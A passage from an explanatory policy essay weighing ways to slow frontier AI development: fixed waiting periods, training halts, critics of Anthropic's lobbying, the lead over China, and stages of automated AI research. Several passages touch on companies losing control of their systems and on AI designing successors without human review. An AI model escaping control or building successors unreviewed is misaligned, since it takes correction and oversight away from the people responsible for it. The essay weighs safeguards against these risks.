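Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models case by case. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so official approval could let companies continue dangerous work that has been declared safe. This is a strong argument against relying on tests, but a weaker one against a fixed wait, which applies to every significantly more capable model whatever its test results. A ban on superintelligence has the same problem as testing, since somebody must decide when a model surpasses people.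 A pause in all advanced development would avoid that judgement, and if it covered research by existing models, it would also close the gap in a training halt. But it would be by far the most costly option and the hardest to extend to other countries.

### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Other critics distrust the people making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race worsens the risks, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that race when he called for a slower one. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can afford regulation and influence common standards more easily than newcomers can. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's article that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would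 control it.

The waiting period is less open to these complaints than most rules. It applies only at the frontier, so a small company wouldn't have to wait, and it delays the leader's newest model while competitors catch up. A fixed number of days also leaves officials little discretion, although the power to extend it gives them some. Standards written by a few large companies deserve much more suspicion, especially if those companies also choose the measure.

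Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for the critics. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. Under this October draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to a Politico account quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026).

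A model that has just begun to speed up research would rarely meet that standard, because the worst harm might come several model generations later. The draft would therefore have been nearly useless against the danger that worries Amodei most. He now says passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts Anthropic will go on opposing strong bills, and suggests testing this by writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

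### Losing ground to China

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI, according to Formosa Deportiva. Amodei shares some of this worry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to combine any slowdown with limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and better protection against the theft and copying of American models.

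He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up about a tenth to a quarter of that lead. If Chinese companies didn't wait, each 90-day period could shorten the lead by up to three months, and two to four of them might eliminate it. The actual loss would be smaller, because American companies would continue their research with older models and human researchers during the wait.

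The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer a wait to a long halt, and to seek China's agreement before relying on either for long, but it is a weaker reason to do nothing. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that other measures can restrain China in the meantime. If the danger is that a company loses control of its own systems, there is little benefit in reaching that point before China does.

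Domestic rivals are a more immediate problem for a company that slows down alone. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, Freedom Bunker reports, and a Google manager said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A federal law would at least impose the same wait on all American companies.

### Where assistance becomes automation

Another difficulty is that no clear line separates AI that assists research from AI that automates it. Fist and colleagues count any use of AI to speed up AI research as automation, and call it full automation only when AI runs the entire process. Nearly all the important cases fall between the two. A programmer who accepts one line of suggested code is clearly getting assistance. But if an agent writes the whole experiment and the programmer glances at the result before approving it, people could reasonably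 call that assistance or automation.

This is a serious problem for a trigger that depends on how much of the research AI does. It matters less for a waiting period, which keeps a new model out of all research on more capable models, including the one line of code, though staff then have to use an older model for routine work. A perplexity limit also avoids the problem, because it applies to the result of the research. Laws often set numerical limits on gradual scales, such as speed limits on roads. Such limits can work tolerably well if somebody measures reliably and sets the number low enough to leave a margin.

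### Which response fits which stage

Parekh divides the automation of AI research into three stages. In the first, people design the experiments and check the results with help from AI. In the second, AI does most of the work while people supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with no human involvement. He places the industry in the second stage now, which matches Anthropic's ratings of its own research.

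As long as AI mostly assists human researchers, automated research gives little reason to halt training, because people still understand the work, and disclosure and security measures are far less burdensome than a halt. Limits on release are the right response to misuse at this and every later stage, because customers can misuse a model regardless of how its developer built it.

In the middle stage, the most fitting limit is a waiting period long enough for a real investigation, and an independent body should be able to extend it. If people can no longer review what the agents produce, the company should also have to move computing power from capability research to safety, as Fist and colleagues suggest. An authority could stop a training run if the developer couldn't show that it was safe. These measures would slow the research, which a halt in training alone would not do.

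As a company approaches the last stage, a waiting period is no longer enough, because even a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year that no person had designed. A training halt is clearly better than the milder limits only at this point, and only if existing models also stop doing capability research. Verifying the situation and agreeing on a response would probably take months, so the trigger has to come well within the middle stage.
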